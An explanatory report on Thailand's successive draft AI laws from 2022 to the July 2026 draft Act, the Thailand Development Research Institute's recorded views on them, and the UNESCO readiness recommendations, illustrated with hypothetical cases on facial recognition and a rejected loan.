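# The Thailand Development Research Institute on Thailand's Draft AI Laws

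## TDRI, the four draft texts and the record of its input

The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), founded in 1984, is a policy research institute and legally a private non-profit foundation. It supplies technical analysis, most of it economic, to public agencies working on Thailand's long-term development, so it often advises the same state whose policies its researchers criticise. Work on AI law is a small part of its output.

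Thailand has no AI act. Since 2022, two government agencies have published four texts meant to lead to an AI law, but none has come into force. The first would have controlled AI businesses fairly strictly, and the second would mainly have promoted them. The third outlined a single law to replace both, and the fourth, the draft Artificial Intelligence Act of July 2026, is the full text of that law.

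Two TDRI researchers, Khemmapat Trisadikoon and Wichayada Umponkitviwat, wrote the only signed TDRI argument about the drafts considered here. *Navigating Thailand's AI Law*, first published in March 2025, weighs strict regulation against promotion and suggests a "third approach" between them. Trisadikoon, a senior researcher, works on constitutional, administrative and data protection law and on digital change in the public sector. Umponkitviwat, a researcher, works on digital and computer law and on the protection of personal information. Saliltorn Thongmeensuk, a senior research fellow at TDRI, spoke at a roundtable on technology governance in March 2026. TDRI's "Digital Laws and Infrastructure Regulation" team contributed to a UNESCO assessment of Thailand.

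### Acts, decrees and the bodies behind them

Thai drafts on AI have come in two legal forms, acts and royal decrees. An act is a statute that both houses of parliament pass. A royal decree ranks lower, and the Cabinet makes it in the King's name, using a power that an existing act grants. A decree is therefore quicker to make, but it cannot go beyond what that existing act allows.

The 2022 text was a draft decree. According to *Thailand*, a note by Buranatrevedhya and Saekow, two Baker McKenzie lawyers in Bangkok, it would have rested on the Electronic Transactions Act of 2001 and taken from that act its criminal penalty for running a covered business without registration. The 2023 text was a bill for a separate act that did not rest on an earlier statute. The 2026 draft is also a bill for an act, but the government would name the high-risk systems by royal decree once the act was in place.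 Until it did, companies would not know whether their products fell under the act's heavier duties.

The Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE) drafted the 2022 decree. Every later text came from the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which sits under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society. ETDA's plans for 2027 include AI governance, digital identity, help for small firms and the supervision of online platforms, according to the Thai news site SpringNews (2026). The agency calls itself a "Co-Creation Regulator & Facilitator", so it both regulates digital businesses and supports them.

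The National AI Committee, chaired by the Prime Minister, sits above the agencies and oversees the national AI plan. Sources disagree about when it was formed. UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) says it was appointed in 2022, while *Governance Meets Reality* (Tanaset, 2026), a review by a policy specialist at a Thai government research and innovation office, says it was formed in 2025. The earlier date is more likely, since Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat describe a resolution that officials of the committee passed at a meeting in 2022. The digital economy minister chairs a second body with a similar name, the National Digital Economy and Society Committee, which reviewed the core structure of the draft Act in June 2026.

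Nearly all of these texts share two ideas. The first is risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Under the 2022 draft, for example, the provider of a chatbot would have had to disclose some information to its users, while the provider of AI for a medical device might have had to register before offering it. Thai drafters had the European Union's AI Act as their model. The second idea is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a firm tries out a product under relaxed or adapted rules while the regulator monitors and advises it. According to Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat, firms in a sandbox would still have to obey existing law on matters such as data privacy.

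### From the 2022 decree to the 2026 draft Act

| Text | Drafter | Legal form | Public hearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 draft decree | ONDE | Royal decree under the Electronic Transactions Act | Late 2022 |
| 2023 promotion bill | ETDA | Separate act | Early 2023, then a revised version in mid-2023 |
| 2025 draft principles | ETDA | Outline of an act | May and June 2025 |
| 2026 draft Act | ETDA | Separate act | 9 July to 14 August 2026 |

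Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat call the first text the "Regulated AI Law" and the second the "Supported AI Law". They date the decree to April 2022 and treat the national AI plan, which the Cabinet approved on 26 July 2022, as the signal that the government was changing direction. They say the plan runs from 2022 to 2030, but its official title, as printed by UNESCO, has 2022 to 2027. The plan covered legal and ethical readiness, infrastructure, skills, research and wider use of AI in the economy. ETDA's promotion bill followed a few months later.

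However, Buranatrevedhya and Saekow place ONDE's public hearings on the decree in late 2022, after the Cabinet had approved the plan. A first draft may well have existed in April, so the two dates need not conflict. But ONDE was still taking a strict decree to the public in the autumn, so it had not treated the plan as an order to stop. In 2023 the government had two open drafts, from two agencies and with different aims, and the two lawyers could not say with confidence what would happen to either.

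Nothing happened for about two years. Then, on 2 May 2025, ETDA took the matter up again with a session explaining the principles of a new, single law. According to *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025), a report of that session by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, ETDA said that the earlier drafts had followed the EU's framework and that changes in Thai law and technology called for a fresh look. The report gives 9 June as the last day for comments, but Digital Policy Alert's *Thailand* (2026), a log of policy changes, records a consultation from 9 May to 23 June. ETDA probably extended the deadline after the firm published its report in mid-May.

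In *An intelligent approach to AI governance*, Leesa-nguansuk (2025) reported in the Bangkok Post on 28 June that ETDA planned to put the draft before the Cabinet by the end of July. No bill came out of any Cabinet review that summer. The following April, Tech for Good Institute's *Governing Frontier Technologies in Thailand* (2026) described the principles as still "undergoing refinement" and put enactment two to three years away.

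The full draft appeared in July 2026, but accounts differ on the day. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) says that ETDA released it on 2 July for a hearing "expected to be approximately 30 days". Baker McKenzie's *Thailand Draft AI Act seven key implications* (2026), Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026), Tanaset and the Digital Policy Alert log all give 9 July. The Tilleke & Gibbins note is dated 2 July and summarises the draft in detail, so lawyers must have had the text by then. Most likely, the draft began to circulate on 2 July, three days after the ministerial committee's review, and ETDA opened the formal consultation a week later, which makes 9 July the better date for the consultation.

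The hearing closed on 14 August. Tanaset wrote that month that Cabinet review was the next step. On 28 August, The Active (2026), a public broadcaster's news site, described the draft as still in preparation in a report on a human rights assembly.

There is fairly good evidence that the Cabinet had not approved the draft by late October. On 20 October ministers took note of all the draft acts that they had already approved and that had yet to become law, 39 in total. bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) gives the breakdown, which also shows the road that a Thai bill travels. Five drafts were with the Office of the Council of State, the government's legal drafting body, which examines a bill after the Cabinet has accepted it in principle. Two were with a committee that coordinates business with the House of Representatives, 21 were in the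 House and 11 in the Senate. The newspaper names every draft at the first two stages, among them bills on cannabis, start-ups and a new university, and the AI Act is not there. It names only some of the 32 drafts in parliament. For the AI Act to be one of the others, it would have had to clear the Cabinet and the Council of State within ten weeks of the end of its hearing, which is hard to believe of a bill with this history. (One of the drafts in the House is a new Electronic Transactions Act, to follow the statute on which ONDE's decree would have rested.)

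The latest report is PostToday's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026), which on 18 November listed the country's first AI law among the things ETDA was still pushing for. No Cabinet decision on it has surfaced since. If parliament passes the draft in its present form, the provisions on risk control, supervision and serious incidents will not apply until 180 days after publication.

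### What TDRI has put on record

The article by Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat is the clearest evidence of what anyone at TDRI thinks about an AI law. It came out on 18 March 2025, more than six weeks before ETDA presented its new principles, so it discusses the choice between the decree and the promotion bill. The two researchers write under their own names and call their central judgement "the authors' view". They say tentatively that Thailand "may need" a third approach and that the question requires further review. They do not present the article as TDRI's institutional position.

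The Tech for Good Institute, a non-profit that works on technology policy in Southeast Asia, published it first, and an Asian Development Bank site later carried the same text. The institute's seed funding came from Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company with a clear interest in how the region regulates digital services. The funding gives some indication of the audience, but it is no reason to think that Grab shaped the argument.

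The UNESCO readiness report is a much larger work, and TDRI's share in it is harder to isolate. It applies the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a standard UNESCO questionnaire that helps governments assess how prepared they are to carry out the organisation's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The assessment covers legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical dimensions. Its findings draw on surveys, consultations and in-depth interviews with more than 30 institutions from government, universities, business and civil society, and the organisers held workshops to validate the results. The European Union paid for the project.

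Two Thai science agencies, the National Science and Technology Development Agency and its electronics and computer centre, NECTEC, led the work, gathered the data and coordinated the other bodies. The acknowledgements credit TDRI's digital law team with a "critical role" in engaging stakeholders, analysing policy and formulating recommendations suited to Thailand. That role was substantial, and its last part bears directly on what the report recommends about law, but it does not make TDRI the author. The acknowledgements do not name the team's members, and the report does not attribute any recommendation to the body that proposed it.

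They also thank ETDA and ONDE for "pivotal roles". The two agencies that drafted Thailand's AI texts thus helped with the assessment that found the country's legal safeguards inadequate. Where a later draft matches one of the report's recommendations, the idea may just as easily have come from ETDA as from the report. In the foreword, UNESCO's assistant director-general, Lidia Brito, explains that the 2021 Recommendation rests on the belief that light-touch regulation is not enough. Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat worry more about rules that are too strict, so the article and the report start from different premises and do not form a single TDRI doctrine.

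The roundtable of 19 March 2026 in Bangkok gives the weakest evidence of the three. The Tech for Good Institute convened it with the Office of National Higher Education Science Research and Innovation Policy Council, the government office where Tanaset works. Saliltorn was one of seven listed moderators and speakers. The others came from the two host organisations, the Digital Economy Promotion Agency, the Big Data Institute, Chulalongkorn University's law faculty and a trade association of digital platforms. In April, the organisers published takeaways on AI rules, digital sovereignty and data sharing, which they attributed to "stakeholders", "participants" or the discussion. The published summary does not show whether Saliltorn proposed, accepted or disputed any particular recommendation.

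No formal TDRI submission to any of the public hearings is known. One may exist, since ETDA took comments on the 2025 principles online and an organisation can file its views there without publishing them. All three items predate July 2026. TDRI's researchers had the decree and the promotion bill when they wrote, and the roundtable's participants had the 2025 principles, but there is as yet no known published assessment of the draft Act itself by anyone at the institute.

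## Strict regulation, promotion, and the third approach

Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat present Thailand's choice as between the 2022 draft decree and the 2023 promotion bill. Legal scholars helped to write both. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler (2025) compare the Thai drafts with the EU's AI Act in *Developing Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Thailand*. They report that ONDE worked on the decree with Chulalongkorn University's law faculty and held seven workshops before the public hearing. ETDA's bill came out of a project with Thammasat University's law faculty and Baker McKenzie. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow work at Baker McKenzie, so their note on the two drafts is well informed but not disinterested.

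### The case for the decree

The best case for regulation is in *Regulation on Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (2024), which two Chulalongkorn law professors, Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang, adapted from the project for ONDE. They start from the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change while few people use it, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, the technology is hard to change. Their example is the internet. Its designers built an open network without security, which helped it grow quickly, and fraud and attacks spread later. They conclude that the state should assess AI's risks early and keep monitoring them.

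They then classify regulation by whether it covers every sector or only one, and whether it applies before or after harm occurs. Thai law already had general rules that applied after harm, such as those on tort and computer crime, and rules for particular sectors, but no general preventive rule for AI. They wanted a royal decree to set a minimum standard on which the authorities for road transport, aviation and other fields could build. They concede that prevention can cost more than it is worth, so they do not want preventive rules for everything.

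ONDE's draft sorted AI services into three groups. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand's Draft AI Regulation* (2023) lists the prohibited uses, which included subliminal techniques that influence behaviour, social scoring, and real-time remote biometric identification in public areas, such as matching faces on live street cameras. The firm describes a fourth prohibited use as AI that accesses sensitive information like age or disability, while Buranatrevedhya and Saekow describe it as AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of groups such as children. The second description is more plausible because it matches a ban in the EU's act, and a ban on processing anyone's age would prohibit a lot of harmless software.

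High-risk services were those on an annexed list that might discriminate unfairly or affect a person's rights and liberties. Examples are AI in critical infrastructure, medical devices and self-driving vehicles. A provider had to register such a system and take "appropriate measures" to control its risks. According to Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, these covered:

- risk management and data governance
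- technical documentation and automatic logs
- instructions for deployers, meaning the organisations that put the system to use
- human oversight and monitoring

If the system fell short, the provider had to correct it. Deployers had to monitor the system as the provider instructed, keep its logs and report national-level risks. Importers and distributors had to check that the system was registered and lawful. Chatbots and deepfakes were in a third group, subject only to transparency duties. The authorities could impose fines, suspend a service or order compensation, in addition to the criminal penalty for operating without registration.

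The decree also required foreign providers with users in Thailand, whether or not those users paid, to register and appoint a local representative. It exempted AI that the Bank of Thailand or the Securities and Exchange Commission already supervised, as long as the regulator's own rules were at least as strict on transparency and fairness.

This was strict by Thai standards but lighter than the EU's act. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler point out that a provider who judged its product not to be high-risk did not have to document that judgement. They also write that the draft did not require a quality management system, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, or a conformity assessment, which is a formal check before sale that a system meets the rules. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins writes that high-risk systems would have needed a conformity assessment, but the academic article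 is probably right, since it compares the two laws duty by duty and the law firm covers the point in half a sentence.

### The case for the promotion bill

The promotion bill also had a register, but its purpose was to help firms. Those that registered with ETDA could get advice from an "AI Clinic". A new AI Innovation Promotion Committee would set policy and standards. Firms could test products in a sandbox, and ETDA drafted separate rules for entering it. The bill also provided for data sharing between government and business, which would matter most to small developers because they cannot easily collect large training sets themselves.

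Other provisions dealt with trust between firms, customers and the state. Standard contract terms would set out a provider's liability and exclude unfair clauses. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, these templates would also make early-stage projects cheaper to arrange. Agencies would have to keep AI providers' submissions confidential, so a start-up could show officials how its product worked with less fear that a competitor would find out. A compensation fund would pay for damage when nobody could identify an accountable party. This can happen when different companies supply the model, the data and the finished service, and the victim cannot prove which one caused the harm.

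The strongest case for promotion is that firms get advice, data and a place to test, and most can start without permission, while some victims get compensation they could not get from the courts.

The bill also regulated AI. Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat write that it required transparency, prevention of bias and user safety. Regulators could set criteria for risk assessment, and ETDA published draft rules on this alongside the bill. According to Buranatrevedhya and Saekow, regulators could also list AI systems for strict supervision, including systems offered from abroad, and ETDA could issue corrective orders to providers whose service was not good enough.

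The two drafts were therefore less opposed than the labels "Regulated" and "Supported" suggest. According to ETDA, both followed the EU's framework. They differed mainly in that the decree placed duties directly on high-risk providers, whereas the bill mostly gave regulators the power to impose duties later. Thailand could also have adopted both. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang deliberately left promotion out of their article, and they explain that ETDA needed an act because its bill was broader, while a decree was enough for minimum preventive rules.

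### Would strict rules make Thailand dependent on foreign AI?

The two TDRI researchers accept that ethics, transparency and preventing bias are important, but they object to a very strict framework on the EU model. They argue that it could hold back Thai developers, while foreign products that already meet demanding standards could stay on the market. Thailand would then rely more on foreign AI, and local firms would have fewer chances to innovate. They add that Thailand's digital rules are multiplying and overlapping, which makes the burden worse, and that countries less concerned about ethics may move ahead faster.

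The argument depends on an unstated premise that compliance is a heavier burden for a small Thai firm than for a large foreign one. This is plausible because much of the cost is fixed. Documenting a system takes about as much work for a hundred customers as for a million. But the paper includes no cost figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Grab, the publisher's seed funder, also has an interest in lighter rules.

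Netipatalachoochote and Pailler agree that assessment, documentation and registration take money and staff, though they don't estimate how much either. They also see a problem with rules that are too loose. The decree told firms to take "appropriate measures" without saying how anyone would check them, and a start-up without a legal department would struggle to work out what was required. In their view, clear and detailed duties would make it easier to comply and would win customers' trust. If they are right, firms could in some respects spend less on complying with a stricter law.

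Dependence can grow under light rules too. Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, told Yoo in November 2024 that Thailand had turned from regulating AI towards maximising its benefits (*Thailand turns pro-AI development after Big Tech, China investment rush*, 2024). The turn followed plans by companies such as Microsoft and Huawei to build data centres in the country. Sak also expected no framework law for four or five years, but ETDA presented its new principles six months later. Foreign data centres may bring skills and investment, but they do not by themselves create Thai developers. To support the dependence argument convincingly, the researchers would need to show that regulation holds local firms back more than a shortage of capital, computing power or data does.

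But they do not think promotion alone is enough, because sandboxes are voluntary and the risks of AI keep changing. They expect opaque systems, biased results and the collection of personal data without permission if rules do not keep up with those risks.

They cite the National AI Committee's 2022 resolution as evidence of the government's position. The Thai version of their article, *การเดินหน้ากฎหมายปัญญาประดิษฐ์ของไทย*, quotes the resolution and places it at the committee's first meeting, which NSTDA's *Prime Minister chairs the first meeting of National AI Committee* dates to 8 December 2022. The resolution calls on the state to support the creation of AI and to develop the law appropriately and carefully, without obstructing development. This favours promotion but leaves plenty of room for binding rules. The national plan does too, since one of its targets was at least one AI regulation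 by 2027, as Netipatalachoochote and Pailler report.

### What the third approach consists of

Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat propose a legal framework that promotes AI in general and keeps some government oversight. The law could limit high-risk uses that might endanger people's safety and lives. Non-binding ethical principles would guide good practice for other uses. The law would also offer guidance on handling high risks and address problems specific to each sector.

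The English and Thai texts differ on how binding that last part would be. The English text refers to "guidelines" and "addressing sector-specific issues". The Thai text is considerably stronger because it combines guidelines for managing risk with specific requirements for each industry.

The Thai text also names ONDE as the drafter of the decree and dates the study and drafting to around April 2022. That fits the publication date of 18 October 2022 in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Draft Royal Decree on Business Operations that Use Artificial Intelligence Systems*, whereas the English text says the government introduced the draft in April. The Thai text gives the national plan its official dates, 2022 to 2027, so 2030 in the English version is a mistake. More importantly, the English text describes the promotion bill more favorably. It calls the bill "more balanced" than the EU's rules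 and says it includes duties on transparency, bias and safety. The Thai text says the bill's mechanisms aim to balance promoting AI against controlling its risks and are more flexible than the EU's act and the decree, but it does not mention those duties.

The researchers fear that promotion alone would lead to bias, opacity and misuse of personal data, but the legal limits they propose are for uses that endanger safety and life. A hiring system that unfairly rejects women would not endanger either, so under the third approach it might face only non-binding principles, existing law and any requirements specific to its sector. By contrast, the decree's high-risk category expressly covered unfair discrimination.

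They also do not specify who would decide which uses are high-risk, whether "limit" means a ban or a set of conditions, whether firms would have to register, or what the penalties would be. The third approach is so far only a general direction for a law, and quite different bills could fit it.

### A start-up that sells facial recognition

Suppose a small Bangkok company sells facial recognition software. One customer wants to use it to spot known shoplifters in live video of a shopping street, and another wants to search recorded footage after a theft.

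Under the decree, the live system would probably be illegal, since it identifies people remotely, in real time and in a public area. The draft allowed only limited exceptions to its bans. Searching recorded footage would probably count as high-risk, since Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat give facial recognition surveillance as an example of that category. The company would have to register, document the system, control its risks and provide for human oversight before selling it. If it sold without registering, it would risk prosecution. A foreign competitor would face the same duties, though it could spread the cost over more customers.

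Under the promotion bill, the company could start selling both products. It could register to get advice, test the software in the sandbox and use standard contract terms with its customers. Regulators might later put facial recognition on the list for strict supervision, but until then the bill would not stop the live system. If the software wrongly identified a shopper as a thief, the compensation fund would probably not pay, because it was for cases in which no accountable party could be found, and the shopper could name both the company and the shop.

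Whether the third approach's legal limits apply to both products depends on how broadly one reads "safety and life". Constant tracking in a shopping street invades privacy, and errors may affect some groups more often than others, but neither is an obvious danger to life, so the limits do not cover either product on a narrow reading. A broader reading might cover them, because a false match could lead to a violent arrest.

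Sector rules could govern facial recognition. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang argue that the police and administrative bodies such as the Bangkok city government need specific measures for the technology, and Thailand had none when they wrote. They also mention uses worth keeping, such as finding missing people and suspects under an arrest warrant.

### Existing law first

Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made a more cautious proposal in a PostToday report of 25 September 2026, after the hearing on the draft Act had closed. He was speaking as an SEC board member, not for TDRI. He wants rules that vary with risk, because AI in a game is unlike AI in national infrastructure, but he sees no need to hurry into a strict law like the EU's. He thinks existing law should first deal with immediate problems such as fraud with cloned voices and discrimination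 in hiring. He also warns that a definition of AI can be so broad that it covers harmless systems or so narrow that it misses dangerous ones. His worry has some basis in the Thai drafts, since the decree's definition was broad enough to include statistical and search methods.

Like the TDRI researchers, Pachara is reluctant to copy the EU, but he would move more slowly. Their third approach includes new legal limits on dangerous uses, whereas he would study the effects before anyone drafts a law. The difficulty, as Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang noted, is that much of the general law applies only after the damage is done. A court can punish a fraudster who clones a voice, but that does not oblige the maker of the cloning tool to assess its risks before release. Relying on existing rules is easier in finance, where the Commission has had its own framework for AI in the capital market since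 2023, according to Norton Rose Fulbright.

Pachara proposes a more direct remedy for dependence than light regulation. He would tie the tax and other privileges that Thailand gives investors in AI and data centres to training for Thai workers, value added in the country and links with the existing electronics industry.

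## Which AI uses to restrict, and what people affected can demand

Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat's third approach would restrict only high-risk uses of AI, but they did not explain how to recognise one. The UNESCO readiness report, to which TDRI's digital law team contributed, examines that question in more detail. Its starting point is that Thailand has no general legal mechanism for classifying AI by risk, holding anyone accountable for what an algorithm does, or giving redress to the people it harms. TDRI's *Thailand AI Readiness Assessment Report 2025* (2025), a short summary on the institute's website, lists the lack of AI-specific laws and risk-based rules first among its key insights.

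### What existing law offers

The most important gap for individuals is that the Personal Data Protection Act of 2019 gives them no explicit right to refuse a decision that a machine makes about them. The act does let people see, correct, delete and transfer their data and withdraw their consent.

UNESCO lists some remedies. People can sue in tort. A 2008 act on unsafe products makes producers liable without proof of fault, and it may cover AI if the law treats the system as a product. Consumer law forbids deceptive practices, which could include hiding from customers that they are dealing with a machine. But nobody keeps a consolidated record of court cases about AI, so it is hard to tell whether these remedies work. People also may not know their rights. In one survey, 87.8% of respondents had heard of the data protection act, but only 3.72% understood it well.

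A special committee must approve any government computer project above 100 million baht (about US$3 million), but it considers only technical feasibility and financial efficiency. An agency could therefore buy software that decides who receives a benefit without anyone having checked whether the software treats applicants fairly.

### What the readiness report recommends

Recommendation 1.3 is to create a national framework for assessing risk. It would set criteria for judging how an AI system could affect fundamental rights, safety, fairness and transparency, and give developers tools for checking their systems from design to use. Work would begin with healthcare, law enforcement, finance, education and critical public services. Low-risk products should not face unnecessary burdens. The framework would "strongly encourage" but not require self-assessment and documentation for any system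 that affects human decisions or public trust. Policymakers should also consider compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, especially for cases where nobody can establish who is legally responsible. ETDA's 2023 promotion bill included a compensation fund for the same problem.

Under Recommendation 1.2, an amended data protection act would let people object to automated decisions and profiling that significantly affect their rights or their access to services. They could also challenge and appeal the results, particularly in public services, credit, employment and education. The recommendation does not specify who would hear an appeal or whether that must be a person, so a company could run the same software again and count that as a review.

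Recommendation 1.4 proposes a guideline for public agencies that buy AI, similar to the United Kingdom's. It would help agencies decide whether they need an AI system and how to judge suppliers. It would draw on UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, a tool for examining a system's effects on people throughout the system's life.

The report gives the risk framework high priority and a deadline of 2026. The individual rights and the procurement guideline have low priority and run to 2030, although most of the 22 recommendations, including one on green electricity for data centres, have high priority. The report does not explain the ranking, but the reason may be that the state needs to know which decisions are serious before it gives people special rights against them. Even so, recommendation 1.2 already names credit and employment, so parliament would not have to wait. On this timetable, a bank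 could assess its own lending software for four years before a rejected customer had any right to contest the decision.

Parliament could act sooner. In July 2026 the news site Prachatai (2026) reported that the House secretariat was taking comments on a People's Party bill to bring the data protection act closer to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The EU regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bill is an obvious place to add the new right. But the bill is also meant to give agencies and companies more flexibility in handling data.

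The roundtable of March 2026, in which TDRI's Saliltorn Thongmeensuk took part, approached risk from the side of companies. They complained that a single AI project could fall under copyright, data protection, consumer, cybersecurity and sector rules all at once. According to the Tech for Good Institute, the discussion produced three priorities:

- a framework based on principles, which would not need constant revision as the technology changes
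- risk classes drawn up together with industry, civil society and technical experts
- separate guidelines for sectors such as health, transport and finance, whose risks differ too much for a single standard

This might not resolve the complaint. A principle such as "be fair" gives a company less direction than a detailed rule does, and guidelines for each sector could add another layer to the existing rules. The guidelines would reduce duplication only if the sector authorities worked from common criteria, such as those in recommendation 1.3.

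### The 2025 principles: regulators draw up the lists

Under ETDA's 2025 draft principles, each sectoral regulator would have listed the prohibited and high-risk AI uses in its own field, on the theory that it knew the dangers best. The act itself would not have listed any. A central agency would have covered fields that had no regulator.

Providers of high-risk AI would have had to run a risk management system, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or the framework of the US standards institute NIST, and report serious incidents. Tilleke & Gibbins explains that falling short of the standard would not automatically have been a violation. But if harm followed, a court could have held the provider liable for a wrongful act. Deployers would have had to keep logs, check the quality of their input data, provide human oversight and notify people whose rights or interests the system might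 affect. They risked liability if they took less care than is expected of professionals. Neither group could have avoided liability by arguing that the AI was unpredictable, because the principles attributed everything an AI system does to a human.

The principles also included three possible rights for individuals: to know when someone uses AI on them, to have the decision explained, and to contest it. ETDA was still considering these rights and thought they might apply only to high-risk AI.

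This is close to recommendation 1.2, and in one respect better, since an appeal is hard to argue without an explanation. The similarity is weak evidence of TDRI's influence, because ETDA presented the principles on 2 May 2025, four days before the workshop that validated the readiness report. ETDA was also running its own project to turn UNESCO's ethics recommendation into Thai policy.

### The 2026 draft Act: four categories and strict liability

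Baker McKenzie divides the systems covered by the 2026 draft Act into four categories. The details below come from Tilleke & Gibbins and from section-by-section comments on the draft by BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

| Category | What it covers | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Subliminal manipulation of behaviour; unfair, broad-scale discrimination based on irrelevant data; other serious risks that a new national committee announces | Nobody may deploy the system |
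| High-risk | Systems that a royal decree names because they affect national security, health, the environment, energy, communications, transport or public utilities | Duties for providers and deployers |
| Licensed | Systems that a further royal decree names | Notification, registration or a licence before deployment |
| Transparency | Deepfakes, chatbots and generative AI | Duties to mark or disclose AI content |

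The authority that supervises the field would also have to consider a high-risk designation necessary. The provider would then have to make the system fit for purpose, transparent, fair and subject to meaningful human control. The deployer would have to manage risks, follow the provider's instructions, appoint capable people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report unforeseen risks to the authorities. Private use at home, research before a product's release and university research with ethics approval would be exempt.

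The transparency duties also cover less risky uses. Developers of systems that generate images, sound or video would have to embed machine-readable marks. Anyone who publishes AI content about sensitive subjects, such as elections, investments or the properties of food and drugs, would have to say that AI made it. Platforms would have to check for such content and label it.

Tanaset reports that the draft proposes ethical impact assessments and a public register for the state's own AI. These measures go further than recommendation 1.4, which is limited to a purchasing guideline and has low priority. A register would also let people find out that an agency uses AI, whereas Thailand's freedom of information act has no procedure for asking.

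The draft's list of high-risk uses differs from the one in UNESCO's readiness report. Both include health, but only the report names finance, education and law enforcement, though some police systems might count as national security under the draft. The draft mostly lists infrastructure, where a failure could affect thousands of people at once. UNESCO's list focuses more on decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or a place at school. The roundtable singled out health, transport and finance, and the draft covers all but finance.

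The three rights from the 2025 principles seem to have disappeared. Neither BSA nor Tilleke & Gibbins mentions a right to an explanation or to contest a decision, and BSA, a trade association that objects to many other provisions, would probably have commented on one. Complaint handling remains as one of 13 subjects on which the regulator may issue guidelines.

People would instead gain an easier claim for damages. Section 62 makes those responsible jointly liable for damage from violations of the act, whether or not they acted intentionally or negligently. The victim could claim the whole sum from any one of them. Those responsible could avoid liability only by showing that an event beyond their control or the victim's own conduct caused the damage, or that they were obeying an official order. UNESCO proposes insurance to deal with culprits who can't be traced. Section 62 takes a different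 approach, and neither BSA nor the law firm mentions compulsory insurance in the draft.

### Objections to the drafts

Tun-atiruj (2025), in *Thailand's draft AI rules are 'too broad' and raise privacy concerns*, reported that experts found the 2025 principles too broad and also faulted them for having no safeguards for medium-risk uses. The 2026 draft partly addresses the complaint about medium risk. Rajah & Tann Asia reads it as requiring operators of medium-risk systems to take preventive measures and label what their systems generate. This helps with fake videos but does nothing about software that ranks job applicants, which generates no content to label and belongs to none of the listed high-risk fields.

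The complaint about breadth is still reasonable. The draft defines an AI system as one developed with "artificial intelligence techniques" but does not define those techniques. BSA suggests the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which a system must infer from its input how to produce a result. This seems a clear improvement, because it would exclude ordinary software that follows fixed rules. BSA also objects that the committee could ban further kinds of AI without any criteria in the act. Some flexibility is useful, because nobody can list every future abuse, but the act should set criteria for bans.

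BSA also argues that if each sector designates its own high-risk uses, the same software will be high-risk in one field and unregulated in another. The roundtable's participants would presumably reply that such differences are sometimes justified, since an error in image recognition matters more in a hospital than in a warehouse. But regulators still need a common test for how much harm is too much, and the draft does not seem to include one. BSA proposes a single central list of uses, such as decisions about hiring, credit, healthcare and housing, which is closer to the readiness report's concerns than ETDA's list is. BSA's list would also free many of the software industry's products from regulation, since software would no longer count as high-risk merely because a power company or hospital uses it.

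Delegation also causes a timing problem. Tun-atiruj (2026), in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*, notes that the bill leaves many key duties to later decrees and guidance, and Rajah & Tann Asia adds that it hardly explains what would count as adequate preventive measures. BSA fears that the 180 days before the duties start could run out before companies know whether they are covered, and it wants 12 to 18 months after each decree is published. The risk is limited because a system has no high-risk duties until a decree names it. But a decree could then apply immediately, so a guaranteed grace period is a reasonable request.

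Strict liability, in section 62, is the most contentious part. BSA wants ETDA to delete the section and rely on existing civil law, under which victims must prove fault. It argues that the section would deter investment and treat harmless products like dangerous ones. But BSA itself says the section covers only damage from violations of the act, and a low-risk product has few duties to violate. Thailand also already has liability without fault under its 2008 act on unsafe products.

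BSA has a stronger point about cloud companies, which might have to pay for a customer's misuse that they could neither see nor prevent. If the cloud company could recover the money from the customer, it would lose money only when the customer could not pay. Either the company or the victim would then have to bear the loss, and a large company can usually insure against it more easily. BSA also asks for protection for firms that follow ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework. The 2025 principles came close to that by using the same standards to define the duty of care.

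The Active reported that a human rights assembly on 27 August planned to push for the draft as a way to assess risks and determine who is responsible.

### A rejected loan

Suppose a noodle seller in Khon Kaen applies for a small loan through her bank's app. Software that the bank bought from another company rejects her application within seconds because it mistakenly matched her with someone who did not pay a phone bill.

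Under present law, she can ask for her data and have the mistake corrected. That helps if she knows about the right and the record is wrong, but not if her data are accurate and the software marks down people who work at market stalls. She has no explicit right to have a person decide. If she sued in tort, she would have to show that the bank acted wrongfully, which is difficult because a bank is generally free to refuse a loan. The act on unsafe products hardly applies to a refused loan.

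The readiness report's recommendations would help her more. She could object to the automated decision and appeal it, which would entitle her to a review but not to the loan. Because finance is in the first group for risk assessment, someone should also have tested the software for errors and bias. Under the 2025 principles, her position would have depended mainly on whether the financial regulator listed lending software as high-risk.

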